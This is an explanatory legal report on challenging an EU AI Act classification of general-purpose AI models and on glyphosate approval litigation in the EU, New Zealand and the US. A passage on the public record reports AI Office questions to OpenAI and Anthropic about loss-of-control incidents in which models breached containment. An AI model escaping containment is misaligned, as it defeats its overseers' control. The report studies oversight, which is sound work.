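A campaign group has no formal way to contest a model's classification. Any person or organisation can use the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool*, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists public interest organisations as possible users. But the tool covers AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, rather than the models inside them, and it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. People who work with a provider can report it anonymously through the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which would help if the provider had misled the Commission in its rebuttal.

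Groups can also write to the AI Office or to members of the panel. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official said the office would monitor the concerns of citizens and national regulators. That doesn't oblige the office to answer them. The European Ombudsman can investigate a complaint that the Commission handled a case badly, but can't overturn the decision.

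EU member states have more influence. Each has a seat on the European AI Board, which can give the Commission opinions on qualified alerts. Under Article 88, national market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to use its investigative powers when their own work requires it. The Commission doesn't have to follow the Board's opinions or grant the authorities' requests.

A member state's stronger option is to sue under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it seek the annulment of a Commission decision without showing that the decision affects it. France, for example, could challenge the Commission's acceptance of a rebuttal for an American model. It would have two months to sue, normally counted from the decision's publication or, if it wasn't published, from when France learned of it. If France won, the Commission would have to decide again,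 and the compute presumption would probably apply to the model in the meantime.

A failure to designate is harder to challenge. Member states can sue an institution under Article 265 TFEU for failing to act, but they have to show that it had a duty to act, and the word "may" in Article 52 of the AI Act suggests that the Commission has no such duty.

Non-EU states have no seat on the Board and no right to complain under the Act. They can go to court, since the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in 2021 that Venezuela could challenge EU sanctions as a "legal person". But like a company or a campaign group, a foreign government must show "direct and individual concern" to challenge a decision that the Commission addressed to someone else.

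### Direct and individual concern

A decision is of direct concern to an applicant if it changes the applicant's legal position by itself, leaving no discretion to whoever implements it. When the Commission accepts a rebuttal, it changes the provider's duties but not the legal rights or obligations of other people, even though they may face more danger as a result. A campaign group would therefore probably fail this test.

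Individual concern is even harder to show. The Court defined it in 1963 in *Plaumann*, in which a clementine importer challenged the Commission's refusal to let West Germany lower its import duty on the fruit. The Court required applicants to show that the decision affected them because of attributes peculiar to them, or circumstances that set them apart from everyone else, and so singled them out much as it would the addressee. The importer lost because anyone could start importing clementines.

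People who object to a widespread danger have found the test especially hard to meet. In 1998 the Court denied standing to Greenpeace and local residents who had challenged EU funding for power stations in the Canary Islands, because the decision affected the residents in the same way as anyone else living or working there. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from several countries argued that the EU's climate targets were too weak. The Court held that climate change might affect each of them differently, but that this was not enough to give them standing.

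Francis Jacobs, an adviser to the Court, pointed out in 2002 that under this test, the more people a measure affects, the less likely it is that any of them can challenge it. He proposed a looser test, which the Court rejected. A model that could help someone start a pandemic endangers nearly everyone, so probably no private person could contest its clearance. If the Commission cleared a model involved in the July breach, Hugging Face might argue that the breach set the company apart, but it would still have to show direct concern.

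The treaty has an easier rule for "regulatory acts" that need no implementing measures, under which a challenger must show only direct concern. The rule covers acts of general application, and a decision about one company's model is unlikely to be one. A campaign group also could not join France's case, because the Court's statute bars private parties from intervening in disputes between member states and EU institutions.

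Environmental groups can avoid the test through internal review, a procedure for asking an EU institution to reconsider its own act under environmental law. The procedure probably wouldn't cover a classification decision, because the group must allege a breach of environmental law and the Commission classifies models by their capabilities and reach. Annex XIII mentions energy consumption only as a way of estimating how much computing power a developer used. A group could argue that the AI Act counts as environmental law, which means EU legislation that contributes to the treaty's environmental objectives. Those objectives include protecting human health, and the Act lists environmental protection among its aims. EU judges have also accepted that some health effects of genetically modified crops fall within the procedure.

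### One model, two decisions

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10^25 operations. Under Article 51(2), Heron is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The company notifies the Commission under Article 52(1) and argues under Article 52(2) that Heron performs far worse than the leading models.

| | The Commission rejects the rebuttal | The Commission accepts the rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
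| Heron's status | Systemic risk (Article 52(3)), with a place on the public list (Article 52(6)) | No systemic risk, and no express duty in Article 52 to announce it |
| The company | Can sue as the addressee (Article 263 of the treaty) | Has nothing to contest |
| A downstream provider | Can complain if the company neglects Article 55 (Article 89(2)) | Can't rely on Article 55 |
| The scientific panel | Can alert the AI Office to a concrete risk (Article 90(1)(a)) | Can do the same, or dispute the classification (Article 90(1)(b)) |
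| A member state | Can sue (Article 263) | Can sue (Article 263) |
| A campaign group or non-EU state | Would need direct and individual concern (Article 263) | Would need direct and individual concern (Article 263) |

Suppose the Commission accepts the rebuttal, and five months later a researcher finds a way of prompting Heron that makes it as capable as the leading models. A member state that learned of the decision when it was made has missed the deadline to challenge it in court. Even a timely case would not have helped much, because the EU courts judge a decision on the facts as they stood when the institution made it. The researcher's best hope is to persuade 31 members of the panel to issue an alert, after which the Commission could designate Heron under Article 52(4). If the Commission had instead designated Heron at the start, the company could soon have presented new evidence under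 Article 52(5) without anyone's vote.

### The public record so far

By early December 2026, there seemed to be no public report of a rebuttal, designation or qualified alert, and no published list of models with systemic risk. The lack of reports is weak evidence that none existed, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish rebuttals and the panel sends its alerts through a secure interface.

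The AI Office had begun to use its other powers, which took effect on 2 August, and sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations of models.

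The panel has also had some influence without issuing a formal alert. In *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the European Commission reported on 25 November that panel members had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments. If the office shares the answers with the panel, they could give it grounds for an alert.

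### The case for expert filtering

There are good reasons for the present design. A serious rebuttal would contain trade secrets and perhaps details of how to draw dangerous abilities out of the model. The panel's experts have signed confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel*, whereas a campaign group in open litigation would either have to see this material or argue without it. The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. An open right of complaint could occupy much of their time with weak objections, some from rivals hoping to burden a competitor.

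The panel also doesn't seem too reluctant to issue alerts. Most members are academics, and one member is Miles Brundage, whose proposals for independent auditing would give outsiders much more access to developers' evidence. The Commission justified requiring a majority vote by citing an alert's possible implications for the provider, which is reasonable if an alert can lead to an investigation. Because the law presumes that models above the compute threshold pose systemic risk, the Commission will probably clear relatively few of them, which limits how many it can clear wrongly.

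These arguments support limits on who may read the file and which objections deserve a full investigation, but not denying a group with new evidence the right to an answer. The panel could examine the evidence in confidence and give the group brief reasons if it decided against an alert. The shortage of staff also makes mistakes by the AI Office more likely, and the Commission selected the experts who would have to tell it that it had wrongly cleared a model.

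## The EU glyphosate renewal and the lawsuits against it

In November 2023, the European Commission renewed the EU's approval of glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, for ten years. Environmental groups that wanted a ban would have struggled to sue over the renewal itself, because they would have had to show that it was of direct and individual concern to them. Instead, they asked the Commission for an internal review and then challenged its answer in court. These cases closely resemble a reverse appeal, since the groups contest an official finding that a product is safe enough to sell. Campaign groups have won several pesticide cases this way since 2025, but no win has taken glyphosate off the market.

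### How the Commission renewed the approval

The EU approves a pesticide's active substance, the ingredient that kills the weed or pest, and each member state then authorises the products that contain it. A first approval lasts up to 10 years and a renewal up to 15. The General Court (2025), the lower of the EU's two courts, explained in *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* that these limits force regulators to reassess substances periodically, so that those posing unacceptable risks do not stay on the market.

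Manufacturers start the renewal procedure. An industry consortium submitted the file on glyphosate, and national agencies from France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden made the first assessment, according to *Next step*, a statement by PAN Europe, a network of groups that campaign against pesticides. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) advised on whether glyphosate is a carcinogen, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed the risk assessment. In July 2023, EFSA reported no "critical areas of concern", its term for problems that affect every proposed use. But it found a high long-term risk to mammals in 12 of the 23 proposed uses, and gaps in the data.

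Member states voted twice on the Commission's proposal to renew, and neither vote produced a qualified majority for or against it. In the second vote, the states in favour represented 42% of the EU's population, according to PAN Europe. Under the rules, the decision then passed to the Commission, which renewed the approval 17 days before it would have expired. Euronews (2024) reported a Commission spokesperson as saying the decision rested on "robust science and evidence" from ECHA and EFSA.

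### The disagreement with IARC

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015. ECHA has twice concluded that the evidence does not justify calling it a carcinogen.

Some of this conflict comes from the difference between hazard and risk. A substance is a hazard if it can cause harm at some dose, and its risk is how likely it is to cause harm at the doses people encounter. IARC assesses only hazard. It puts red meat in the same category as glyphosate because its categories describe how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes. EFSA assesses risk, so IARC and EFSA could both be right.

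IARC and ECHA are harder to reconcile because ECHA's classification also concerns hazard. EU law bars the approval of substances in the two highest categories of carcinogen, with narrow exceptions, so the Commission could hardly have renewed glyphosate if ECHA had agreed with IARC. (A capability trigger resembles a hazard test, since it depends on what a model can do rather than on how likely anyone is to cause harm with it.)

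IARC relied on published studies, including some of commercial weedkillers, while the EU agencies also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had paid for. The agencies also interpreted tumours in laboratory animals differently. PAN Europe accuses the EU agencies of using insensitive statistics, in particular two-sided tests, which test for a fall in tumours as well as a rise and so require stronger evidence of a rise. A result with a p-value of 0.04 on a one-sided test typically has a p-value of about 0.08 on a two-sided one, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. It also complains that the EU agencies chose a method not designed to detect tumours becoming more common as the dose increases.

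In reply, the Commission and ECHA relied on an analysis by Kenny Crump, a consultant who considers all the tumour increases false positives. This is a serious possibility, because a hundred comparisons with a cut-off of 0.05 should produce about five apparent effects even if the substance does nothing. PAN Europe objects that Crump has a history of defending industries linked to asbestos and lead. That is a reason to check his calculations carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

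### Internal review, step by step

Before 2021, groups could not use internal review against pesticide approvals, because it covered only acts that concerned particular parties. The EU widened the procedure after a complaint to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee. A campaigner quoted in PAN Europe's *NGOs Challenge Glyphosate Re-approval in EU Court* recalls that for decades only manufacturers could challenge these decisions in court. In December 2020, the Court of Justice held that even the Brussels regional government, which had banned glyphosate locally, lacked standing to challenge the previous renewal, as Genetic Literacy Project's *EU Court of Justice tosses Brussels lawsuit seeking to ban glyphosate weedkiller* (2020) reports.

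According to the European Commission, a group whose main stated aim is protecting the environment now has eight weeks from an act's adoption or publication to request a review. Other members of the public can apply under certain conditions, through a lawyer or an environmental group. The Commission published the glyphosate renewal on 29 November 2023, so the deadline was 24 January 2024. The Commission lists five requests against the renewal, at least three of which arrived on the last day.

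The request must allege a breach of environmental law and use facts or legal arguments to raise "substantial" doubts about the Commission's assessment. The applicant doesn't have to prove that the substance is dangerous, but has only eight weeks to find faults in an assessment that took the authorities years.

The Commission then has 22 weeks to reply. Unless the request is plainly unfounded or unsupported, the Commission has to re-examine the act and justify it. The request goes to the department responsible for the rules under which the Commission adopted the act, so officials may well be reviewing their own department's work.

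In the glyphosate cases, the 22 weeks ended on 26 June 2024, and the Commission refused the requests that day. PAN Europe announced the refusal of its request at the time, and Agence Europe's *PAN Europe to lodge an appeal before EU Court of Justice* covered it that week. Some accounts, including PAN Europe's own statement on going to court and Agence Europe's *Opposed to re-approval of glyphosate, PAN Europe is bringing case* (2024), wrongly date this refusal to September.

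Applicants probably received a later formal version in September. The Commission dated its refusal 26 June but did not send the German text to two German groups, Deutsche Umwelthilfe and Aurelia Stiftung, until 13 September, according to *Skarga wniesiona w dniu 12 listopada 2024 r* (2025), a Polish-language notice of their case in the Official Journal of the European Union. The delay mattered because applicants have two months from notification to sue, plus ten days for distance. The German groups sued on 12 November, which would have been too late if the period had begun in June.

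A group can ask the General Court to annul the refusal, and it has standing because the Commission addressed the refusal to it. However, the court reviews only the refusal, not the original act, and the group can't introduce grounds or evidence that were missing from its request. PAN Europe therefore had its experts put all their arguments into the January 2024 request, which it says took significant work.

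Manufacturers can challenge the Commission's decision on a renewal directly, whereas an environmental group can only ask the court to annul the Commission's refusal to reconsider it. When the Commission declined to renew its approval of the fungicide mancozeb, for example, two producers asked the General Court to annul the non-renewal itself, and the court gave its judgment in October 2025 (General Court, 2025).

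### *Antidote Europe v Commission*

Antidote Europe, a group based in Strasbourg, sued in September 2024. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Skarga wniesiona w dniu 26 września 2024 r* (2024) summarises its five pleas:

- The Commission had not carried out a genuine review, and its reasons did not answer the group's objections.
- The renewal breached the precautionary principle, under which regulators can act before they are certain of harm. Antidote pointed to risks to mammals and human health, and accused the Commission of putting economic interests first.
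- Approving a probable carcinogen breached the EU Charter's article on environmental protection.
- The renewal breached the pesticide regulation, because glyphosate had damaged genetic material in human white blood cells and the file did not justify the steps taken to avoid animal testing.
- The Commission had misused its powers by intruding on the member states' responsibility for health.

On 4 November 2026, the General Court dismissed the action as partly inadmissible and partly unfounded, according to a commentary on the European Law Blog. The judges confirmed that applicants can develop an argument in court only if it is closely linked to one in their original request. Applicants can make legal arguments against the Commission's reply, but not ones that change the subject of the dispute. Antidote had asked the court to annul the renewal as well as the refusal, but the court can't annul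 the renewal in this kind of case.

The commentary calls the result paradoxical. The Commission had rejected Antidote's cancer argument because the group relied only on IARC's classification, and had pointed to other authorities that disagreed. A group that receives such an answer learns which further studies it needs, but can no longer submit them. The commentator considers the evidence rules extremely restrictive and thinks the judgment strengthens the case that the EU is violating the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights, and the right to an effective remedy.

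The courts have a reasonable argument for excluding evidence that a group could have submitted earlier. If applicants could hold back their evidence until trial, the Commission would never get a proper chance to correct itself, and groups could use a token request to get round the ordinary rules on standing. These concerns don't justify also excluding a study published after the deadline, or evidence that responds to a point the Commission first made in its reply, because admitting those wouldn't encourage anyone to hold evidence back.

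Antidote's defeat is also weak evidence of how a better-prepared challenge would fare. A request that cites only IARC's conclusion gives the Commission little to rebut, but PAN Europe's coalition has criticised the EU agencies' methods in detail.

### The extension and cypermethrin judgments

Environmental groups had done better a year earlier, on 19 November 2025, when the General Court ruled for them in three cases about temporary extensions, which keep a substance on the market when regulators haven't finished assessing it for renewal. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Plant protection products* (2025), PAN Europe challenged the sixth extension for dimoxystrobin, the French group Pollinis challenged the fifth for boscalid, and Aurelia challenged the fourth for glyphosate, which ran from December 2022 to December 2023.

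The Commission can grant an extension only if the delay is due to "reasons beyond the control of the applicant", meaning the manufacturer. Aurelia argued that gaps in the manufacturers' data contributed to the delay. The Commission answered that the manufacturers had submitted an admissible application on time, and that requests for further information were a normal part of the procedure. It also treated the large amount of data they had supplied as evidence of diligence.

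Bayer, the maker of Roundup, joined the case on the Commission's side. It argued that the dispute had become pointless when the Commission renewed glyphosate's approval in 2023. It also claimed that Aurelia had no right to internal review because promoting beekeeping was not environmental protection, and that Aurelia had not shown that getting documents from the manufacturers earlier would have sped up the procedure.

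The judges rejected all of these arguments. They held that the Commission must examine, on the specific facts, whether the manufacturer caused or contributed to the delay, even if the authorities were partly responsible. The Commission had not examined what information was missing or how much delay the gaps had caused. According to the press release, the court also found it unlawful to grant a series of short extensions instead of calculating the time needed in each case.

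The second success concerned the full renewal of cypermethrin, an insecticide. The Commission had renewed it in 2021 although EFSA had identified critical areas of concern, including a high risk to honeybees. PAN Europe lost at first. According to IEU Monitoring, the General Court held in February 2024 that such concerns did not prevent renewal if the Commission imposed measures that would actually reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

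The Court of Justice overturned that result on 18 December 2025. According to *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved*, by PAN Europe, which won the case, the Commission had relied on measures such as cutting spray drift by 99% without showing that they were realistic. It had also renewed the approval of cypermethrin without properly assessing the long-term toxicity of a product containing it. The court required the Commission to explain in detail why it was renewing a substance despite EFSA's critical concerns.

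### Errors of law and disputes about science

The groups that won did so without having to persuade judges that a pesticide was dangerous. In Aurelia's case, the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal because the Commission had misread the condition for an extension, "irrespective of the accuracy of the facts" that Aurelia relied on. Bayer's argument about whether the procedure would have been quicker therefore didn't matter. In the cypermethrin case, PAN Europe could use EFSA's own conclusions against the Commission.

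Antidote relied on IARC, whose conclusion the EU agencies had already rejected. Judges are understandably reluctant to choose between expert bodies, and if a disagreement were enough to win, almost any contested approval would be vulnerable. The drawback is that internal review works best when the Commission has ignored its evaluators and worst when the evaluators are wrong, as when insensitive tests lead to a false clearance.

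The boundary between law and science isn't sharp. Whether farmers can cut spray drift by 99% is a factual question, and the two courts reached different results on the same renewal. It helped PAN Europe that it could frame the question as whether the Commission had adequately justified its decision. The coalition challenging glyphosate can try this too, but it will be harder because EFSA reported no critical areas of concern.

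Groups also lose if they are really challenging legislation. On 2 September 2026, the General Court ruled against two organisations that had used internal review to contest the member states' annual emission allocations. *Who Can Demand Justification for the EU's Climate Ambition?* (Eckes and Mähönen, 2026) explains that groups can't use the procedure to indirectly challenge a level of climate ambition set by the legislature. By the same reasoning, a challenger could dispute whether an AI model had reached a trigger set in legislation, but not whether lawmakers had set it too high.

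Finding an error in the Commission's reasoning requires access to its documents, and getting access can take years. In 2021, the environmental law group ClientEarth asked for the member states' positions and votes on cypermethrin and mancozeb. The Commission refused, and ClientEarth sued that August. The General Court ruled in ClientEarth's favour on 25 March 2026. *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access* (Eccles and Brzeziński, 2026) describes the ruling as the latest of several transparency defeats for the Commission. The courts had suspended the case for several years while related proceedings continued (ClientEarth, *Secrecy in EU pesticide approvals ruled unlawful*, 2026), but a group that needs such documents for an internal review has only eight weeks to get them.

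New scientific evidence is also hard to use in a challenge. Agence Europe's *MEP Christophe Clergeau supports new legal challenge by three associations* reported that in September 2024 Clergeau, a French member of the European Parliament, suggested that a leukaemia study by the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian cancer research centre, might reopen the debate on glyphosate. Groups that had filed their requests in January 2024 could not add such evidence to their court cases. The Commission can review an approval at any time in the light of new findings, but groups have no comparable right to make it do so.

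### What the winners gained

The November 2025 judgments annulled the Commission's refusals to review the extensions, but did not annul the extensions. The operative part of the dimoxystrobin ruling annuls the refusal and orders the Commission to pay PAN Europe's costs (Official Journal of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court of 19 November 2025*, 2026). Glyphosate's one-year extension had expired almost two years before Aurelia won. According to the European Law Blog commentary, the three rulings had little practical effect because the Commission had already taken most of the renewal decisions.

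In May 2026, Aurelia formally called on the Commission to re-examine the one-year extension. The Commission answered in July that the later ten-year renewal had made a review unnecessary. On 16 September, Aurelia sued the Commission for failure to act. Aurelia Stiftung's press release *Glyphosat* (2026) argues that a later approval can't cure an earlier illegality.

Aurelia has a good argument that the Commission must give it a new answer, because annulling the refusal left Aurelia's original request undecided. The General Court also held in 2025 that Aurelia still had an interest in the case after the renewal, since the Commission was likely to repeat its mistake. But this doesn't settle whether the Commission must now review an extension that has expired. The Commission could claim to comply by applying the correct test to future extensions.

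A more recent ruling shows that failure-to-act cases can succeed. On 25 November 2026, the General Court found that the Commission had unlawfully failed to set a new timetable for its promised proposal to ban cages for farm animals, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *European citizens' initiative 'End the Cage Age'* (2026). But the judges relied on a specific duty that lasted as long as the Commission intended to act, whereas Aurelia has to rely on the general duty to comply with judgments. If Aurelia wins, it may get only a reasoned reply about an approval period that ended in 2023.

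The cypermethrin victory could have more effect because that renewal was still in force. The judgment came four years after the renewal and only requires the Commission to decide again, much like a remittal, though PAN Europe thinks it should lead the Commission to withdraw the approval. The Commission could try to keep the approval by giving better reasons, but the 99% reduction in spray drift would be difficult to defend without new evidence.

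The extension judgments may matter more for future decisions, since the Commission must now examine the manufacturer's role before it grants more time. But ClientEarth reports that the Commission has proposed approving pesticide chemicals for unlimited periods. If lawmakers agree, there will be fewer renewals and extensions, so groups will have fewer chances to request a review.

### The cases still pending

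| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | IARC classifies glyphosate as probably carcinogenic |
| 12 December 2017 | The Commission renews glyphosate for five years |
| 2 December 2022 | The Commission extends the approval by one year |
| 30 January 2023 | Aurelia requests a review of the extension |
| 3 July 2023 | The Commission refuses Aurelia's request |
| 28 November 2023 | The Commission renews glyphosate until 15 December 2033 |
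| 24 January 2024 | Antidote, PAN Europe's coalition and the two German groups request reviews of the renewal |
| 26 June 2024 | The Commission refuses these requests |
| August 2024 | Agir pour l'Environnement and two other French associations sue |
| 26 September 2024 | Antidote sues |
| 12 November 2024 | Deutsche Umwelthilfe and Aurelia sue over the renewal |
| 12 December 2024 | PAN Europe's coalition announces its court action |
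| 19 November 2025 | The General Court rules against the Commission in the three extension cases |
| 18 December 2025 | PAN Europe wins the cypermethrin appeal |
| 25 March 2026 | ClientEarth wins its access-to-documents case |
| 16 September 2026 | Aurelia sues the Commission for failure to act |
| 4 November 2026 | Antidote loses |

By early December 2026, no judgment in the coalition's case had been publicly reported. ClientEarth, one of the coalition's six members, said in March that it expected the court to set a hearing date within months and to rule in 2026. PAN Europe reports that Bayer has also joined this case. In February 2025, the consumer organisation foodwatch (2025) applied to join on the coalition's side.

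The French associations' case has progressed further. The General Court heard it in the spring of 2026 but had not ruled by 30 October, 26 months after they filed it, according to Agir pour l'Environnement's *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026). The association claims that the Commission's lawyers struggled for six hours to justify the renewal, but it is a litigant in the case, so its account is weak evidence of how the judges will decide.

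Some of the coalition's and the German groups' arguments resemble those that succeeded over cypermethrin. The coalition argues that the authorities never assessed the long-term toxicity of the representative glyphosate product, as opposed to the active substance. The German groups argue that the Commission's measures to manage indirect harm to biodiversity are inadequate, partly because it renewed the approval while still asking the manufacturers for information about that harm. The court can rule on both arguments without deciding whether glyphosate causes cancer.

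## Glyphosate findings reviewed by courts in New Zealand and the United States

In June 2022, a US appeals court set aside the Environmental Protection Agency's finding that glyphosate is "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans", but did not decide whether it causes cancer. In October 2025, New Zealand's High Court upheld the national regulator's decision that it had no grounds to reassess glyphosate. Neither case took glyphosate off the market. In both countries, campaign groups could ask a court to review the regulator's decision itself, whereas in the EU they ask for review of a refusal to reconsider the decision.

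### The request to New Zealand's regulator

Glyphosate has been on sale in New Zealand since the 1970s. The Environmental Protection Authority has never reassessed it under the current law, the Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996. Section 62 of that act lets anyone ask the Authority to decide whether there are grounds for a reassessment, such as "significant new information" about a substance's effects.

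If the Authority finds grounds for a reassessment, it follows a procedure much like the one for a new application. Environment Guide explains that this can lead to looser controls, stricter controls or the loss of the approval. The act also allows an approval to be suspended during the reassessment.

Section 62 gives outsiders a right to an answer when they bring new evidence about a product already on the market, which the EU AI Act does not. New Zealand's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms (Hazardous Substances Assessments) Amendment Act 2022* requires the Authority to decide such requests in writing, give reasons and notify the public.

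The Environmental Law Initiative (ELI), a charity that brings environmental cases, made its request in September 2023, according to an Authority statement in AgScience's *EPA seeks feedback about new weedkiller for wheat and barley crops*. The Authority's first announcement gave the date as February 2024. ELI wanted a full risk assessment rather than a ban. It told Rural News Group (2024) that its evidence showed effects on the human nervous and hormone systems, and that glyphosate was a possible human carcinogen.

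In July 2024, a committee of the Authority decided this was not significant new information. The Authority later told RNZ (2025) it had no evidence that the risks of glyphosate had changed. In 2021, it had publicly asked for information on how people used the chemical, and it said nothing it received justified changing the restrictions.

### Why the High Court left the judgment to the Authority

ELI applied for judicial review, in which a New Zealand court examines whether a decision was lawful rather than whether it was right. According to Parks Managers' *High Court supports EPA decision on glyphosate review*, ELI argued that the Authority had used the wrong legal test and had not fully considered the new evidence. Justice Karen Grau rejected both arguments on 17 October 2025.

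When ELI appealed, it summarised the judge's reasoning in a statement published by Scoop, *Environmental Law Initiative Takes Glyphosate Case To Court Of Appeal*. The judge accepted that the Environmental Protection Authority could set a high threshold for "significant" information, because its power under section 62 is "highly discretionary and administrative". In deciding whether ELI's evidence was significant, the Authority could weigh it against existing evidence, mainly from the EU's assessments. The judge found that the Authority had sufficiently considered the act's purposes and principles, because its decision referred to them. ELI lost the case, so its summary may be slanted, but the Authority also says the judgment confirmed its "wide discretion" over whether to reassess a chemical.

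There are good reasons for this discretion. Scientists publish so much about glyphosate that the Authority might never finish reassessing it if every worrying study counted as significant. In *Environmental lawyers' bid for reassessment of weedkilling glyphosate rejected* (2025), Shaun Presow, who manages reassessments at the Authority, told RNZ that some of the research did not meet international standards of reliability. The Authority has to separate good studies from bad ones, and comparing them with existing evidence is an obvious way to do it.

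But weighing all the evidence is the purpose of a reassessment. If the Authority does this when deciding whether to hold one, a group must nearly win the argument before the full procedure begins. ELI argued that this approach was inconsistent with the act's precautionary intent.

ELI's better objection was that the Authority had no earlier assessment to compare the new information with. According to ELI, the Authority acknowledged that it had no record of any risk assessment of glyphosate in New Zealand, and the court did not address what "significant new information" means in that situation. The Authority instead relied on European assessments that campaign groups are now challenging in the EU courts. If those assessments are wrong, New Zealand may repeat the error. The European assessments also may not fully cover the roughly 90 glyphosate products approved in New Zealand, some of which,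 ELI says, contain added ingredients more toxic than glyphosate.

The Court of Appeal will not settle these questions in this case, because ELI abandoned its appeal on 5 May 2026.

New Zealand judges don't always give regulators this much freedom. *A new era in environmental litigation* (2025), by the law firm Anderson Lloyd, lists ELI's win against a regional council that had let an irrigation scheme discharge nutrients. The High Court held that the council could not legally permit the discharge if it might significantly harm aquatic life. That law limited what the council could approve, whereas section 62 leaves the Authority to judge whether information is significant. Clark (2025), in *Increasing Evidentiary Burdens in Recent Judicial Review Cases?*, suggests that New Zealand courts may be starting to demand more evidence from decision-makers, but considers it too soon to call this a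 major shift.

### The US finding and "substantial evidence"

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had less choice about whether to examine glyphosate. A pesticide needs an EPA registration before anyone can sell it, and since 2007 Congress has required the agency to review each registration every 15 years, even if nobody brings it new evidence.

In an interim decision in January 2020, EPA found that glyphosate posed no risks to human health and was not likely to cause cancer. Two groups of petitioners challenged the decision in the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. The case is named after the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, but the other petitioners, led by Rural Coalition and including farmworker organisations, made the successful argument about cancer. Monsanto, the maker of Roundup, joined the case to defend the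 decision.

On 17 June 2022, Judge Friedland (2022) wrote for the three judges in *NRDC v. USEPA* that "substantial evidence" did not support EPA's finding on cancer. This standard requires relevant evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate" for the agency's conclusion. The judges can't overturn a finding merely because the evidence would also support the opposite one, but they do require the agency's reasoning to be coherent and consistent, and EPA's was not.

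Standing was a smaller obstacle than it is under EU law, because the challengers did not have to meet its test of individual concern. Monsanto argued that Rural Coalition had no right to bring a separate claim under the Endangered Species Act. The judges disagreed because the group's members had declared that they regularly took part in activities involving species such as the whooping crane, which they said glyphosate threatened.

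### The conflict with EPA's own guidelines

EPA said it was following its 2005 guidelines for assessing carcinogens. These offer five descriptions of a chemical:

- carcinogenic to humans
- likely to be carcinogenic
- suggestive evidence of carcinogenic potential
- inadequate information
- not likely to be carcinogenic

The last description requires data that are "robust for deciding that there is no basis for human hazard concern".

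EPA's own paper on glyphosate and cancer described the data differently. Most of the human studies it examined linked exposure to at least a somewhat higher risk of non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells. Analyses that pooled these studies estimated that exposed people were 30% to 50% more likely to develop it. EPA thought that chance, bias or other exposures, such as diesel fumes, might explain the link, and concluded that it could not determine whether glyphosate was associated with the disease.

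EPA may have been reasonable to say that it could not reach a conclusion about lymphoma, but that is closer to "inadequate information" than to "not likely". The judges held that EPA could not treat this as consistent with a finding that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. In 2015, the same court had rejected EPA's similar argument that inconclusive studies proved the insecticide sulfoxaflor did not cause unreasonable harm to bees.

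The judges also found three conflicts between EPA's handling of the rodent studies and its guidelines:

| | What EPA did | What the guidelines say |
|---|---|---|
| Past data on how often untreated animals develop a tumour | Used them only to discount signs of cancer | They can strengthen a result as well as weaken it |
| Statistical tests | Discounted tumour increases that passed one kind of test but failed another | Passing either test is enough to reject chance as the explanation |
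| High doses | Discounted tumours at doses of about 1,000 mg per kg of body weight a day or more | Results at the highest dose generally count, unless the dose was so toxic that toxicity alone explains them |

An invented example shows why the choice of statistical test matters. Suppose a tumour appears in none of 50 untreated rats, and in 1, 2 and 4 rats in groups of 50 given three evenly spaced, rising doses. A pairwise test compares one treated group with the untreated rats. Even for the highest dose, it gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.06, just above the 0.05 cut-off. A trend test, which checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises, gives about 0.01 because it uses all four groups. Under the guidelines, this increase would count as unlikely to be due to chance, whereas EPA would have counted the non-significant pairwise result against it.

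EPA replied that a statistically significant result on one test does not prove that glyphosate caused the tumours. The judges accepted that a significant trend is not conclusive, but found that EPA had not coherently explained why a non-significant pairwise test should outweigh it.

EPA's argument about high doses was more reasonable. It estimated that people's exposure to glyphosate would not exceed 7 mg per kg a day, and the tumours appeared at doses about 140 times higher. The judges did not say that this difference was irrelevant to human safety, but under the guidelines EPA must decide whether a chemical is a hazard before it considers exposure. At that first stage, it could have disregarded the high-dose tumours if it understood how they formed and knew that the process would not occur at lower doses, but it gave no such explanation.

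The judges could draw on earlier scientific criticism of EPA's analysis. EPA's research office had criticised how the pesticide staff interpreted the human studies and disagreed with the "not likely" finding. A panel of scientific advisers commissioned by EPA had objected to the agency's use of past data, its demand for a significant pairwise result and its dismissal of results at high doses. The panel was divided on the overall finding, since some members thought the rodent results were consistent with chance. But it concluded that EPA did not appear to follow the guidelines in several respects, and EPA changed little in response.

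### What EPA did after losing

The judges annulled the health part of the interim decision and told EPA to analyse the question again, though they acknowledged that EPA might reach the same conclusion with better reasoning. They refused to cancel glyphosate's registration, which they said would be disproportionate and highly disruptive. They were willing to annul the health finding partly because it had imposed no new restrictions, so removing it would not cause disruption.

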